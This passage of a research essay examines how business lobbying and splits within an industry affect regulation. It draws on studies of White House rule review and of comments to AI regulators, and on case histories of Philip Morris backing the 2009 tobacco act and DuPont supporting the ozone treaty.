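Disagreement can be studied more closely at a further stage of review, when an agency sends an important rule to the White House's Office of Management and Budget before issuing it. Interest groups can ask the office for meetings about the rule. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups lobbied on only 126 of them. For those rules, software calculated the percentage of the text that differed between the version the agency submitted and the version it published.

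Rules tended to change more when there was more lobbying. They also tended to change more when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. In one case, drug industry groups lobbied on a Food and Drug Administration rule that ended exemptions for medicines containing ozone-depleting substances. One group asked for a delay for an asthma drug, no public interest group took part, and the final rule gave that drug another year. Haeder and Yackee treat the case as suggestive, since the agency might have had other reasons for the extension.

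One study argues that agreement among lobbyists gives White House officials a clear signal and makes it safe to grant a favor. When lobbyists disagree, any change will anger someone, so officials are more likely to leave the text alone. The study measured conflict between business and public interest groups, but the same logic should apply to competing firms. If so, a stalemate between firms would kill a bill in Congress but might protect a safety rule under White House review, because the agency has already written the rule and officials can most easily publish it unchanged.

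The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* cites these results as further evidence that White House review weakens regulation, because business lobbyists usually ask for weaker protections. The advocacy group may be right about what lobbyists ask for, but the study measured how much a rule's text changed and how important the changes were, which doesn't show whether the rule became weaker.

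A company's influence on an agency may depend on who it lobbies with. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts a 2012 study of lobbying coalitions by Nelson and Yackee among the research showing that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. But the political scientist Maraam Dwidar studied comments that organizations had signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015, and found that agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions made up of different kinds of organizations, but not those of coalitions dominated by business (Maxwell School, *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, 2021). A company that wants a safety rule may therefore do better to sign a letter with doctors and consumer groups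 than with other companies.

### Whether public attention explains the difference

Smith found that business often loses when it is united, while Haeder and Yackee found that rules change most readily when only businesses lobby. Public attention could explain both results. Voters and reporters follow a fight in Congress over air pollution, but few of them read the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

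Two of the rulemaking studies support this explanation. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) analyzed 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments and found that groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Presidential attention had no such effect. Dwidar likewise found that coalitions had more influence over rules with a low public profile.

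Public attention is probably only part of the answer, because the studies also define unity and winning differently. For Smith, unity is agreement across the business community, which tends to draw opposition. In the White House study, if only business lobbied on a rule, then by definition no public interest group did. Opposition may therefore matter as much as public attention. Smith also asked who won in Congress, while the rulemaking studies looked for changes of wording in rules that were going ahead anyway. If business lost a vote on an air pollution law and two years later persuaded the agency to relax the limits in it, Smith would correctly record a defeat and Yackee a success.

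Where firms fight over a safety rule therefore matters. A public quarrel between famous companies may attract reporters and voters, and so help groups that want a stricter rule, while a dispute over a definition in an agency filing is unlikely to attract anyone. This is an inference from the studies' results, since none of them measured whether splits increase public attention.

### Evidence in comments on AI rules

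If competing firms do expose each other's errors, written comments are a natural place to do it. Regulators seem to want that kind of help. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Tran and colleagues examined what commenters have submitted to AI regulators. They collected 40 federal requests for comment on AI from 10 agencies, including proposed rules and general requests for information. After removing very short comments and mass mailings, they had 2,664 comments, and they used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

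Although businesses build the technology, their comments cited fewer sources than comments of equal length from every other group except individuals. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Companies mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that represent them cited more laws and government documents.

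All kinds of organizations commonly cited their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, about 5 percent of those in that part of the analysis, accounted for 55 percent of these citations, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies capture AI regulators through public comments alone by burying them in technical information. They add that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

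The study is good evidence that the companies haven't crowded outside groups out of the written record. It is weaker evidence on whether companies correct each other, because it treats all businesses as one category, so a comment from a firm that wants a rule counts the same as one from a firm that doesn't. Counting citations also misses the information that competitors are best placed to supply. For example, a company can report what its own safety tests cost without citing anything, and no university could give the regulator that information.

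The study also doesn't measure influence, partly because many of the requests haven't yet led to a rule. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis by Alexander Love (2026) that gives reason for caution about assuming influence. It covered 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule didn't change. Agencies often discussed comments from well-funded groups only to reject them, which Love explains as a way to build a record that will stand up in court.

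### Whether supporting firms lobby as hard as opponents

A split might help a rule only if the firms that support it act, and they often do less than their opponents. In *Doing it for the firms*, a preliminary draft, Lastra-Anadón (2023) found that the most carbon-intensive companies and those from countries with lax rules lobbied the European Commission most on climate policy. There was little sign of lobbying by companies that stood to gain from stricter rules, such as the cleanest ones. Lastra-Anadón inferred each company's interest from its emissions and home country, so a clean company that lobbied only through an association might appear not to have lobbied.

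American evidence is less one-sided. Kennard found that a substantial share of the firms lobbying on the 2009 climate bill supported it. In Kang's data for 2007 and 2008, the main renewable energy lobbies spent $30 million and the main oil and gas lobbies spent $161 million, but the renewable lobbies spent about 19 times as much relative to sales. That ratio somewhat exaggerates their effort, because the spending includes trade associations and the sales figures cover only companies. Much of this lobbying also concerned subsidies and taxes rather than safety rules. Still, the data suggest that firms on the smaller side of a dispute can lobby very actively and be heavily outspent because their opponents are bigger.

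Equal spending might not produce equal results. In Meng and Rode's study of the 2009 climate bill, lobbying by firms that expected to lose from it was more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. One would expect this, since defenders of existing policy have an advantage.

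## A market leader backs regulation: tobacco

For decades the American cigarette companies defended existing policy together, but then two of them broke away. Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, did so in court in 1996. Philip Morris, the largest, began asking for federal regulation in 2000 and helped negotiate the law that now governs cigarettes.

### Liggett settles

In 1994 Mississippi sued the major cigarette companies to recover what it had spent on smokers' medical care, and other states followed. The companies had fought smokers' lawsuits for forty years without paying a settlement. Liggett, which had about 2 percent of the market, became the first to settle when it reached an agreement with five states in March 1996. It also accepted some of the limits on marketing to young people that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was then proposing, which the other companies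 opposed. In March 1997 it settled with 22 states on tougher terms. It promised them a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years, acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over internal documents.

The admission weakened the other companies' defense. Cigarette executives had sworn before Congress in 1994 that nicotine wasn't addictive, as Barker recounts in *Thank You for Regulating*. Lawyers for sick smokers could now rebut that testimony with another cigarette maker's admission.

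The documents were a bigger threat, because they included notes from meetings where the companies' lawyers had planned their defense together. The other companies went to court to keep the notes secret. They argued that clients who defend themselves jointly share a legal privilege, which one of them can't give up for the rest. Liggett gave the disputed papers to the courts under seal, so judges had to decide whether the privilege applied or the companies had lost it by using their lawyers to further a fraud.

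Three months after Liggett's second settlement, the larger companies agreed to a national deal with the state attorneys general. They would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation, and in return class-action lawsuits against them would end (Redhead and Burrows, 2008, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). Liggett's defection probably hastened the deal, but the companies were also under pressure from lawsuits by forty-one states and an April 1997 federal court ruling that the FDA could regulate cigarettes.

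The deal needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's bill to carry it out raised the price to $516 billion and gave the companies less legal protection, so they turned against it and spent $40 million on advertising. The bill failed in the Senate in June 1998. That November the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement, a narrower contract with 46 states. It cost them about $206 billion over 25 years and restricted their advertising, but it didn't change the FDA's powers.

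Liggett had commercial reasons to settle. A single large verdict could have bankrupted it. Its owner was also trying to take over the parent company of R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest cigarette maker, and the parent's shareholders worried about the lawsuits. Liggett later joined the 1998 agreement on terms that let it sell roughly its existing share of the market without making the payments that raised its competitors' cost per pack.

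### Why Philip Morris changed sides

The FDA had issued its own rule in 1996 limiting how tobacco could be sold and marketed to minors, on the theory that a cigarette is a device for delivering a drug, nicotine. Philip Morris and the other large companies sued, and on March 21, 2000, the Supreme Court ruled for them 5 to 4. The Court held that Congress had never given the FDA this power. It added that existing law required drugs and devices to be safe and effective, so the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes if it regulated them.

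Three weeks before that ruling, Philip Morris had announced that it was open to some regulation. It kept asking for regulation after it won, so it wasn't simply giving in to a rule it could no longer stop. Its internal papers suggest it was worried about what might come later. According to a 1995 company report, some restriction was inevitable and it was "better to shape the agenda than to stand pat and fight". The report is quoted in PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation*, an article by a critic of the company.

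In October 1998 Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, argued for regulation in a 23-page memo. He compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol, gambling and fatty foods, and found that unelected officials could not ban any of them or order major design changes to make them safer. He wanted cigarettes treated the same way. According to Landman, a researcher who studies tobacco industry documents, Berlind warned that FDA authority under the existing law "could ultimately lead to a new Prohibition". A statute written specially for tobacco would remove that danger. Barker adds that the company thought it safer to get such a law from a Republican Congress than to wait for a Democratic one.

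Philip Morris also hoped that regulation would help it in court. Berlind proposed that the government keep consumers informed about the inherent risks of smoking, while adults remained free to take them. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, interpret this as an attempt to move responsibility for those risks from the companies to the government. They point out that the warning labels Congress required in 1965 had already given the companies a defense against smokers' lawsuits. When a draft bill in 2000 left smokers free to sue under state law, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill with such a clause, even though it wanted regulation.

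A third motive was to improve Philip Morris's image. *Fortune* magazine ranked the company the second most admired American corporation in 1990 but 147th in 1997. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* reports that the company's market research found 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. This figure, which the company's critics often cite, measures what people expected others to believe, so it doesn't show that 63 percent would have felt safer themselves.

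FDA regulation attracted Philip Morris partly because its competitors opposed it. Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004) quotes a March 2001 memo in which a consultant predicted that other tobacco companies would probably oppose FDA regulation and wrote that this "provides Philip Morris with a chance to distinguish itself from its competitors". A company with this motive benefits when its industry is divided and has no reason to persuade its rivals to support regulation too.

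The most familiar explanation is market position. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and limits on advertising would make it harder for competitors to take customers from Marlboro. This is plausible, but it rests mostly on inference by competitors and outside observers. Roll Call, Landman, and Glantz and colleagues quote passages from company papers, but those passages are about lawsuits, prohibition and reputation. Barker also points out that advertising limits would probably shrink the whole market. If sales fell by 10 percent, a company with half the market would need to raise its share to almost 56 percent to sell as many cigarettes as before.

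### From private talks to the 2009 Act

Philip Morris first backed bills that suited it better. Barker describes how the company publicly criticized two early ones while quietly rallying support for them, so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating terms to Congress. Three bills from 2001 and 2002 would have barred the FDA from ordering changes that made cigarettes "unacceptable for adult consumption". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the leading anti-smoking lobby, called one a sham, and none advanced.

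In November 2001 a Philip Morris executive, Steven Parrish, wrote to Scott Ballin, a veteran anti-smoking advocate, to propose talks on a bill to regulate tobacco. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, had watched such bills fail for a decade and decided that his side needed a new strategy. After negotiations in the Senate collapsed in the fall of 2003, the staff of Senator Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, quietly restarted them. Philip Morris and the Campaign spoke several times and met at least once, and neither told its closest allies. The Justice Department was suing Philip Morris at the time, and the American Lung Association's policy chief called it "an evil company". In May 2004 Philip Morris and the Campaign both endorsed the resulting bill.

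That bill took five more years to become law:

| Date | Vote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | Senate, 78–15, as part of a tax bill | House negotiators removed it in October |
| August 2007 | Senate committee, 13–8 | No vote in the full Senate |
| April 2008 | House committee, 38–12 | Went to the full House |
| July 2008 | House, 326–102 | The Senate never took it up |
| April 2009 | House, 298–112 | Went to the Senate |
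| June 2009 | Senate, 79–17, then House, 307–97 | President Obama signed it |

Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38 percent of the market, said they supported FDA regulation in principle but opposed this bill. Reynolds called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Its spokeswoman argued that existing trends tend to continue when companies can't communicate with customers, as Higgins reported in *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (2009). She also warned that the approval process could make it impossible to introduce less harmful products. Lorillard mainly feared that the FDA might eventually ban ordinary cigarettes. It wanted Congress to write the advertising limits of the 1998 agreement into law instead.

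Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, replied that the bill would hold every manufacturer to the same standards. The Campaign conceded that Philip Morris might gain market share, but a spokesman said that shrinking the total market mattered more. Senator Richard Burr of North Carolina, Reynolds's home state, offered a rival bill that would have moved tobacco regulation out of the FDA. Its only co-sponsor was the state's other senator.

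### What Philip Morris gained and gave up

The Act bans cigarettes with flavors such as strawberry and chocolate but exempts menthol, by far the most popular flavor. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion, and more than three-quarters of Black smokers smoked them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, written for Congress in May 2009, says the exemption was "widely viewed" as made in exchange for Philip Morris's support. This is evidence of how people saw the exemption, but a document or a negotiator's account would be stronger evidence of why it was included. Roll Call's account of the 2004 talks lists several concessions but doesn't include menthol.

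The exemption also did little to hurt competitors. Lorillard, which fought the bill, made Newport, the best-selling menthol brand. If Philip Morris did insist on the exemption, it was protecting cigarettes in general, including a rival's. *NAATPN Withdraws Support for FDA Tobacco Legislation* (2008) reports that the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network was the first group to leave the coalition behind the bill over the exemption. In June 2008 seven former federal health secretaries asked Congress to ban menthol too.

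The link to Philip Morris is clearer for the limits on the FDA's strongest powers. Under the Act, the agency can't ban cigarettes or require companies to cut nicotine to zero. Philip Morris had asked for such limits in a 2001 policy paper. Roll Call reports that the Campaign accepted them in the talks even though many health advocates wanted the FDA to have those powers. The rest of the industry wanted the same protection, so the limits gave Philip Morris no advantage over its competitors. Glantz and colleagues, who criticize the Act, concede that these clauses don't seriously hamper regulation.

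The Act regulates existing cigarettes less strictly than new ones. Those on sale in the United States on February 15, 2007, can stay on the market without FDA review. A newer product needs the agency's approval unless it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one or only a minor modification of it. Companies could also sell products introduced in the law's first 21 months while the FDA considered their claims of equivalence. The Congressional Research Service attributes this grace period to the industry's worry that the agency would be slow to start work. There is no comparable evidence that Philip Morris asked for these rules, although it had the best-selling brand and therefore the least need for new products.

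The advertising limits, which Philip Morris's competitors feared more than any other clauses, came from the FDA's 1996 rule. They ended brand sponsorship of sports events and allowed only black text on a white background in magazines with many young readers. Philip Morris had fought the rule up to the Supreme Court but dropped its opposition to the limits during the talks.

Philip Morris also failed to get terms it had once treated as essential. The final Act leaves smokers free to sue, an issue over which Scruggs had threatened to kill a bill. It also doesn't stop the FDA from making cigarettes unpleasant to adult smokers, although the company had asked for that limit in 2001.

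### Was the bargain necessary?

Health specialists who backed the compromise argued that no law was possible without it. Ballin said advocates who held out for a perfect bill would never get one. History partly supports them. The whole industry fought the McCain bill in 1998, and it died in the Senate. Six years later, with Philip Morris in favor, 78 senators voted for FDA regulation. But the two bills were very different. McCain's would have taken half a trillion dollars from the companies. Its opponents attacked it as a tax increase, and senators never debated its FDA provisions. The 2004 version came with a $10 billion payment to tobacco farmers, which may have won votes from tobacco states.

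Philip Morris's support also wasn't enough to pass the bill. House negotiators blocked it in 2004, and it made no progress in 2005 or 2006. It began to advance after Democrats won Congress in 2006, but in July 2008 President Bush's health secretary wrote that the administration would strongly oppose it. It became law only after Democrats won the White House and larger majorities in the 2008 elections. Philip Morris supported the bill throughout this period, so its position can't explain why the bill failed in 2008 and passed in 2009.

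Glantz and colleagues argued that health groups negotiated expecting long Republican rule, then failed to ask for more when the political situation changed. By 2009 a federal court had also found that Philip Morris and other companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking. Glantz and colleagues objected to the Act giving tobacco interests seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, even nonvoting ones. They also feared that clauses requiring the agency to consider technical feasibility and smuggling would lead to years of lawsuits. In their view, the Act would let the industry regain respectability by presenting its products as "FDA regulated".

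Health groups had some room to strengthen the bill. The version the House passed in April 2009 required warnings on 30 percent of the front and back of each pack, and the final Act requires pictorial warnings on half. Philip Morris kept supporting the bill, and the Senate passed it with 19 more votes than it needed to overcome a filibuster. A menthol ban would have cost the company far more than larger warnings, and might have led it to withdraw its support. But it's hard to show that the bill needed Philip Morris's support to pass in 2009. The company's help probably mattered more in 2004, in getting a workable text through a Republican Senate. Lawmakers were still using much of that text five years later.

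### What the Act has done

Philip Morris's market share fell from about 51 percent in 2009 to about 46 percent in 2024. But this isn't a full test of the prediction that advertising limits would preserve its lead, because a federal appeals court struck down the black-and-white requirement in 2012, before it took effect. American cigarette sales fell by roughly 40 percent between 2009 and 2022, yet Altria's operating profit from smoking products about doubled between 2009 and 2023 because it kept raising prices. It had relied on price increases before the Act too, so the profits are weak evidence that regulation protected it.

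The Act also did little for the company's image at first. In a survey soon after the Act passed, most adult smokers didn't know that the FDA could regulate tobacco, according to *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*. The Campaign didn't want to help the company's image either. In 2006, while backing the same bill, Myers disputed Philip Morris's claim to have changed and cited research finding that it earned more from underage smokers than all its competitors combined (Myers (2006), *New Studies Undermine Philip Morris' Claim It Has Changed*).

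#### Lawsuits and graphic warnings

Reynolds and Lorillard, which had opposed the Act, challenged it in court in 2009, and an appeals court upheld most of it in 2012. In 2011, they and Liggett also sued over the FDA's first set of graphic warnings. Philip Morris joined neither case. A different appeals court struck down the warnings in 2012 because they violated the companies' freedom of speech.

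Philip Morris's restraint didn't last. In 2015 it joined its old opponents in suing the FDA over whether a new label turns a cigarette into a new product, and won in part. When the agency issued a second set of graphic warnings, 11 in all, in March 2020, Philip Morris challenged them in its own lawsuit. A Texas judge blocked the warnings in December 2022 in a case filed by Reynolds and others. An appeals court overruled him in 2024, and he postponed the warnings again in January 2025. More than 15 years after Congress ordered graphic warnings, American cigarette packs still didn't have to carry them.

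Glantz and colleagues were right to expect years of litigation. But the case that stopped the first warnings was decided on First Amendment grounds, not on the procedural clauses they had criticized, so a law written without Philip Morris would have faced the same objection.

#### Menthol and nicotine

The menthol exemption had larger consequences. The industry's non-voting members didn't stop the FDA's scientific advisers from concluding in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. But the agency didn't propose a ban until 2022. Altria opposed it, the Biden White House delayed it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The ban on other flavors took effect three months after the Act became law, because Congress had written it into the statute.

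The FDA cited estimates that a menthol ban would prevent between 324,000 and 654,000 deaths over 40 years. The compromise can't be blamed for all of those deaths, since a bill with a menthol ban might have failed, and the Act preserves states' power to restrict sales. Massachusetts and California have since banned the sale of menthol cigarettes.

The nicotine clause has mattered less. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a nicotine cap low enough to make cigarettes minimally addictive, which the Act allows as long as the cap is above zero. Time and politics have held the agency back more than the limit Philip Morris obtained on its power.

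#### Enforcement

In March 2010, the FDA reissued its 1996 rule on sales and marketing to young people (Redhead and Smith, *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*, 2013), and it has since carried out more than a million shop inspections. It reviewed new products more slowly. The agency made its first substantial equivalence decisions in June 2013, approving two Lorillard cigarettes. In 2015 it ordered four Reynolds cigarettes off the market, so the process both helped and hurt companies that had opposed it.

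The 2007 cutoff has favored cigarettes over newer products. When the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016, nearly all of them had gone on sale too late to be exempt from approval, while established cigarettes such as Marlboro were exempt. This partly supports Reynolds's warning about less harmful products. But the agency has approved some e-cigarettes, including products owned by Reynolds and Altria, and many unapproved ones have stayed on sale because enforcement was weak.

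#### Smoking rates

Smoking has fallen faster since the Act passed. According to the federal National Health Interview Survey, 24.7 percent of adults smoked in 1997, 20.6 percent in 2009 and about 11 percent in 2023. The rate fell by an average of about a third of a percentage point a year before 2009 and about 0.7 points a year afterward.

Most of the acceleration probably had causes other than the Act. In April 2009, two months before the Act passed, a separate law raised the federal cigarette tax from 39 cents a pack to $1.01. States raised their own taxes and banned smoking in more public places, and millions of smokers switched to e-cigarettes. The measures under the Act that might have reduced smoking most, a menthol ban and a nicotine cap, never took effect.

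Some smaller effects are easier to trace to the law. It banned labels such as "light" and "mild", which had led many smokers to think those cigarettes were safer. *Attitudinal Spillover from Misleading Natural Cigarette Marketing* cites research suggesting that this mistaken belief became somewhat less common afterward. Fees that manufacturers pay under the Act also fund the FDA's campaign against youth smoking, which began in 2014. Researchers funded by the agency estimated that the campaign kept as many as 587,000 young people from starting to smoke by late 2016. They compared young people who had seen more of the ads with those who had seen fewer, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

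## A producer with a substitute drops its opposition: ozone-depleting chemicals

Philip Morris wanted regulation that would let it keep selling cigarettes. In the 1980s, by contrast, the American chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty that ended one of its best-known products, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) it sold as Freon.

CFCs don't burn, have low toxicity and were cheap to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and car air conditioners, propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic circuits. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to produce them and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

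In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Almost nothing breaks them down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and forms chlorine monoxide (ClO):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide then loses its oxygen to a free oxygen atom, and the chlorine can attack more ozone:

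ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

### The industry before 1986

In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it also lobbied to delay regulation by two or three years. That same year Johnson Wax, one of its customers, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed. The US government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978.

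European governments rejected that approach, so producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban. DuPont had therefore learned that a purely national rule could reduce its share of the world market.

*Ozone Depletion Revisited* explains that a 1977 law directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate unreasonable dangers to stratospheric ozone. In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit other uses of CFCs and eventually ban them. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which united producers and industrial users against the plan. The threat of regulation soon faded because the Reagan administration disliked the idea and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss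 to between 2 and 4 percent, from earlier figures above 10 percent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

### The break

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted such a rapid loss, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or natural causes explained it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modeled continued growth in CFC production, and almost every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted the scientists' conclusion that production should stay at its existing level, and in September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits.

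Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more collective change, in which DuPont worked to persuade the Alliance's other members and let the Alliance announce its new position first. If they are right, the main split was between American and European producers.

The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. In January 1987 they reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left room for growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

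The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and required industrialized countries to halve both by the end of the 1990s. This was stricter than DuPont had wanted, since the company still maintained that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. DuPont supported the treaty anyway, partly because the alternative was a faster phaseout under American rules alone.

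In February 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 pledge and asked it to stop making CFCs. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on March 4, saying that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. On March 15 a scientific panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 percent in winter. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

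### How ready the substitutes were

Whether DuPont changed sides for profit depends partly on whether it had a substitute to sell in 1986. Dialogue Earth reports that the company had identified a replacement called HFC-134a by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Falkner puts DuPont's spending on substitutes in the late 1970s at about $70 million. But every candidate proved too toxic or too expensive, and the research lapsed until DuPont revived it in 1986.

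Producers began joint toxicity tests on the main candidates only after the treaty. In 1988 the trade press didn't expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont promised it by the end of 1990. Nobody had a close substitute for CFC-113, the solvent used in electronics. HCFC-22, a partial substitute, was already on the market, but it also contained chlorine and destroyed some ozone.

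DuPont had a lead in experience and research capacity, but no finished replacement for its main products. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty and spent over $30 million on them in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, the largest such effort in the industry. In 1986 it would have been betting that it could develop replacements before its competitors, when the competition to do so had barely begun.

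The bet looked attractive because CFCs had become a poor business. Their inflation-adjusted prices had barely moved for over a decade, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few companies could make the substitutes, so margins would be higher too. But customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were available, so only government restrictions on CFCs could create a market for the substitutes. Heckert later said that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

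### Weighing the explanations

The prospect of selling substitutes can't explain the timing by itself. DuPont had its HFC-134a patent in 1980, the year it helped organize opposition to the EPA. Between then and 1986, the ozone hole had alarmed the public, DuPont's own scientists had found that growth was dangerous, and the EPA was again calling for deep cuts. Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would at least bind European competitors, and DuPont's support depended on American negotiators ensuring that the treaty gave those competitors no advantage.

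This doesn't rule out profit as a motive. A company that wanted the new market might well have waited to call for limits until they had political backing, as Kennard's model would predict.

Expiring patents are often cited but are a weaker explanation, since the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998). Pressure from users also explains little about 1986. Consumer brands had forced producers to confront the issue in 1975, but refrigerator and electronics manufacturers mostly wanted to keep CFCs, and DuPont had to win them over.

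Maxwell and Briscoe disagree with Falkner about which year mattered most. Maxwell and Briscoe choose 1986, when DuPont saw its future in substitutes, and argue that the 1988 announcement only sped up a decision already made. Falkner calls the 1988 announcement the key event for the treaty's later development, because a phaseout had seemed impossible until the largest producer endorsed one. Heckert's letter of March 4 suggests that new evidence mattered in 1988, since he was still refusing to stop 20 days before the company said it would. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. This may be true, but managers had considered the economics two years earlier.

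They also disagree about how much the producers gained. Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell, in a 1995 chapter on self-interest and environmental management, treated CFCs as a case where regulation concentrates benefits on the regulated firms and spreads the costs widely. Maxwell, writing with Briscoe, likewise calls the large producers joint winners. Falkner objects that the producers had fought regulation for over ten years, lost a profitable niche and paid heavily to switch, so the treaty was only a second-best outcome for them.

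Later events support parts of both accounts. DuPont built a business in substitutes, but it was smaller than planned. Electronics companies abandoned CFC-113 without waiting for a replacement, and Congress taxed away some of the extra profit that producers could have earned as CFCs became scarce. These setbacks don't show what DuPont expected in 1986, and much of the evidence on that comes from its own officials, who had an interest in how people remembered the decision.

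### From a half cut to a phaseout

The treaty became much stricter within five years. Governments tightened the limits on CFCs and began to restrict hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the group of substitutes that includes HCFC-22.

| Meeting | CFCs in industrialized countries | HCFCs in industrialized countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s | No limit |
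| London, 1990 | Phaseout by 2000 | Voluntary phaseout by 2040, or by 2020 if possible |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phaseout by 1996 | Binding phaseout by 2020, with some uses until 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | No major change | Phaseout by 2020, except for servicing existing equipment until 2030 |

This came partly from new science and partly from further splits among the companies. Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, announced in April 1989 that it would stop production by 1995. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. By the London meeting the Europeans wanted a phaseout by 1997, although ICI and Atochem were more cautious. DuPont, which had led the way in 1986 and 1988, doubted that 1997 was possible, and the United States held out for 2000. So a firm that supports a rule may resist a stricter version two years later.

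Companies that used the chemicals also changed what negotiators thought possible. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and didn't harm ozone. AT&T and other electronics companies found new ways to clean circuits or made the cleaning unnecessary. World consumption of CFC-113, which the industry had recently called essential, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Falkner concludes that companies' technical choices shaped the phaseout schedule and were also shaped by it.

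Some users were slow to replace CFCs. When DuPont planned to stop making them in 1994, American carmakers warned that 140 million cars still needed them for air conditioning. The US government, which had been pressing for a faster phaseout, asked DuPont to keep making them for another year.

### Compliance and recovery

The treaty is still in force, and every country has joined it. Rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. In November 2026, governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, just over half of it new money. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

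Enforcement has been less complete than that figure suggests. In 2018 scientists reported, based on atmospheric measurements, that CFC-11 emissions had risen years after production should have ended. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. But at the November 2026 meeting, governments couldn't agree on how to expand regional monitoring or on new measures against illegal trade.

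The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, for other products. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that feedstock emissions have been larger than expected. These emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

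Even so, the ozone layer has begun to recover. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

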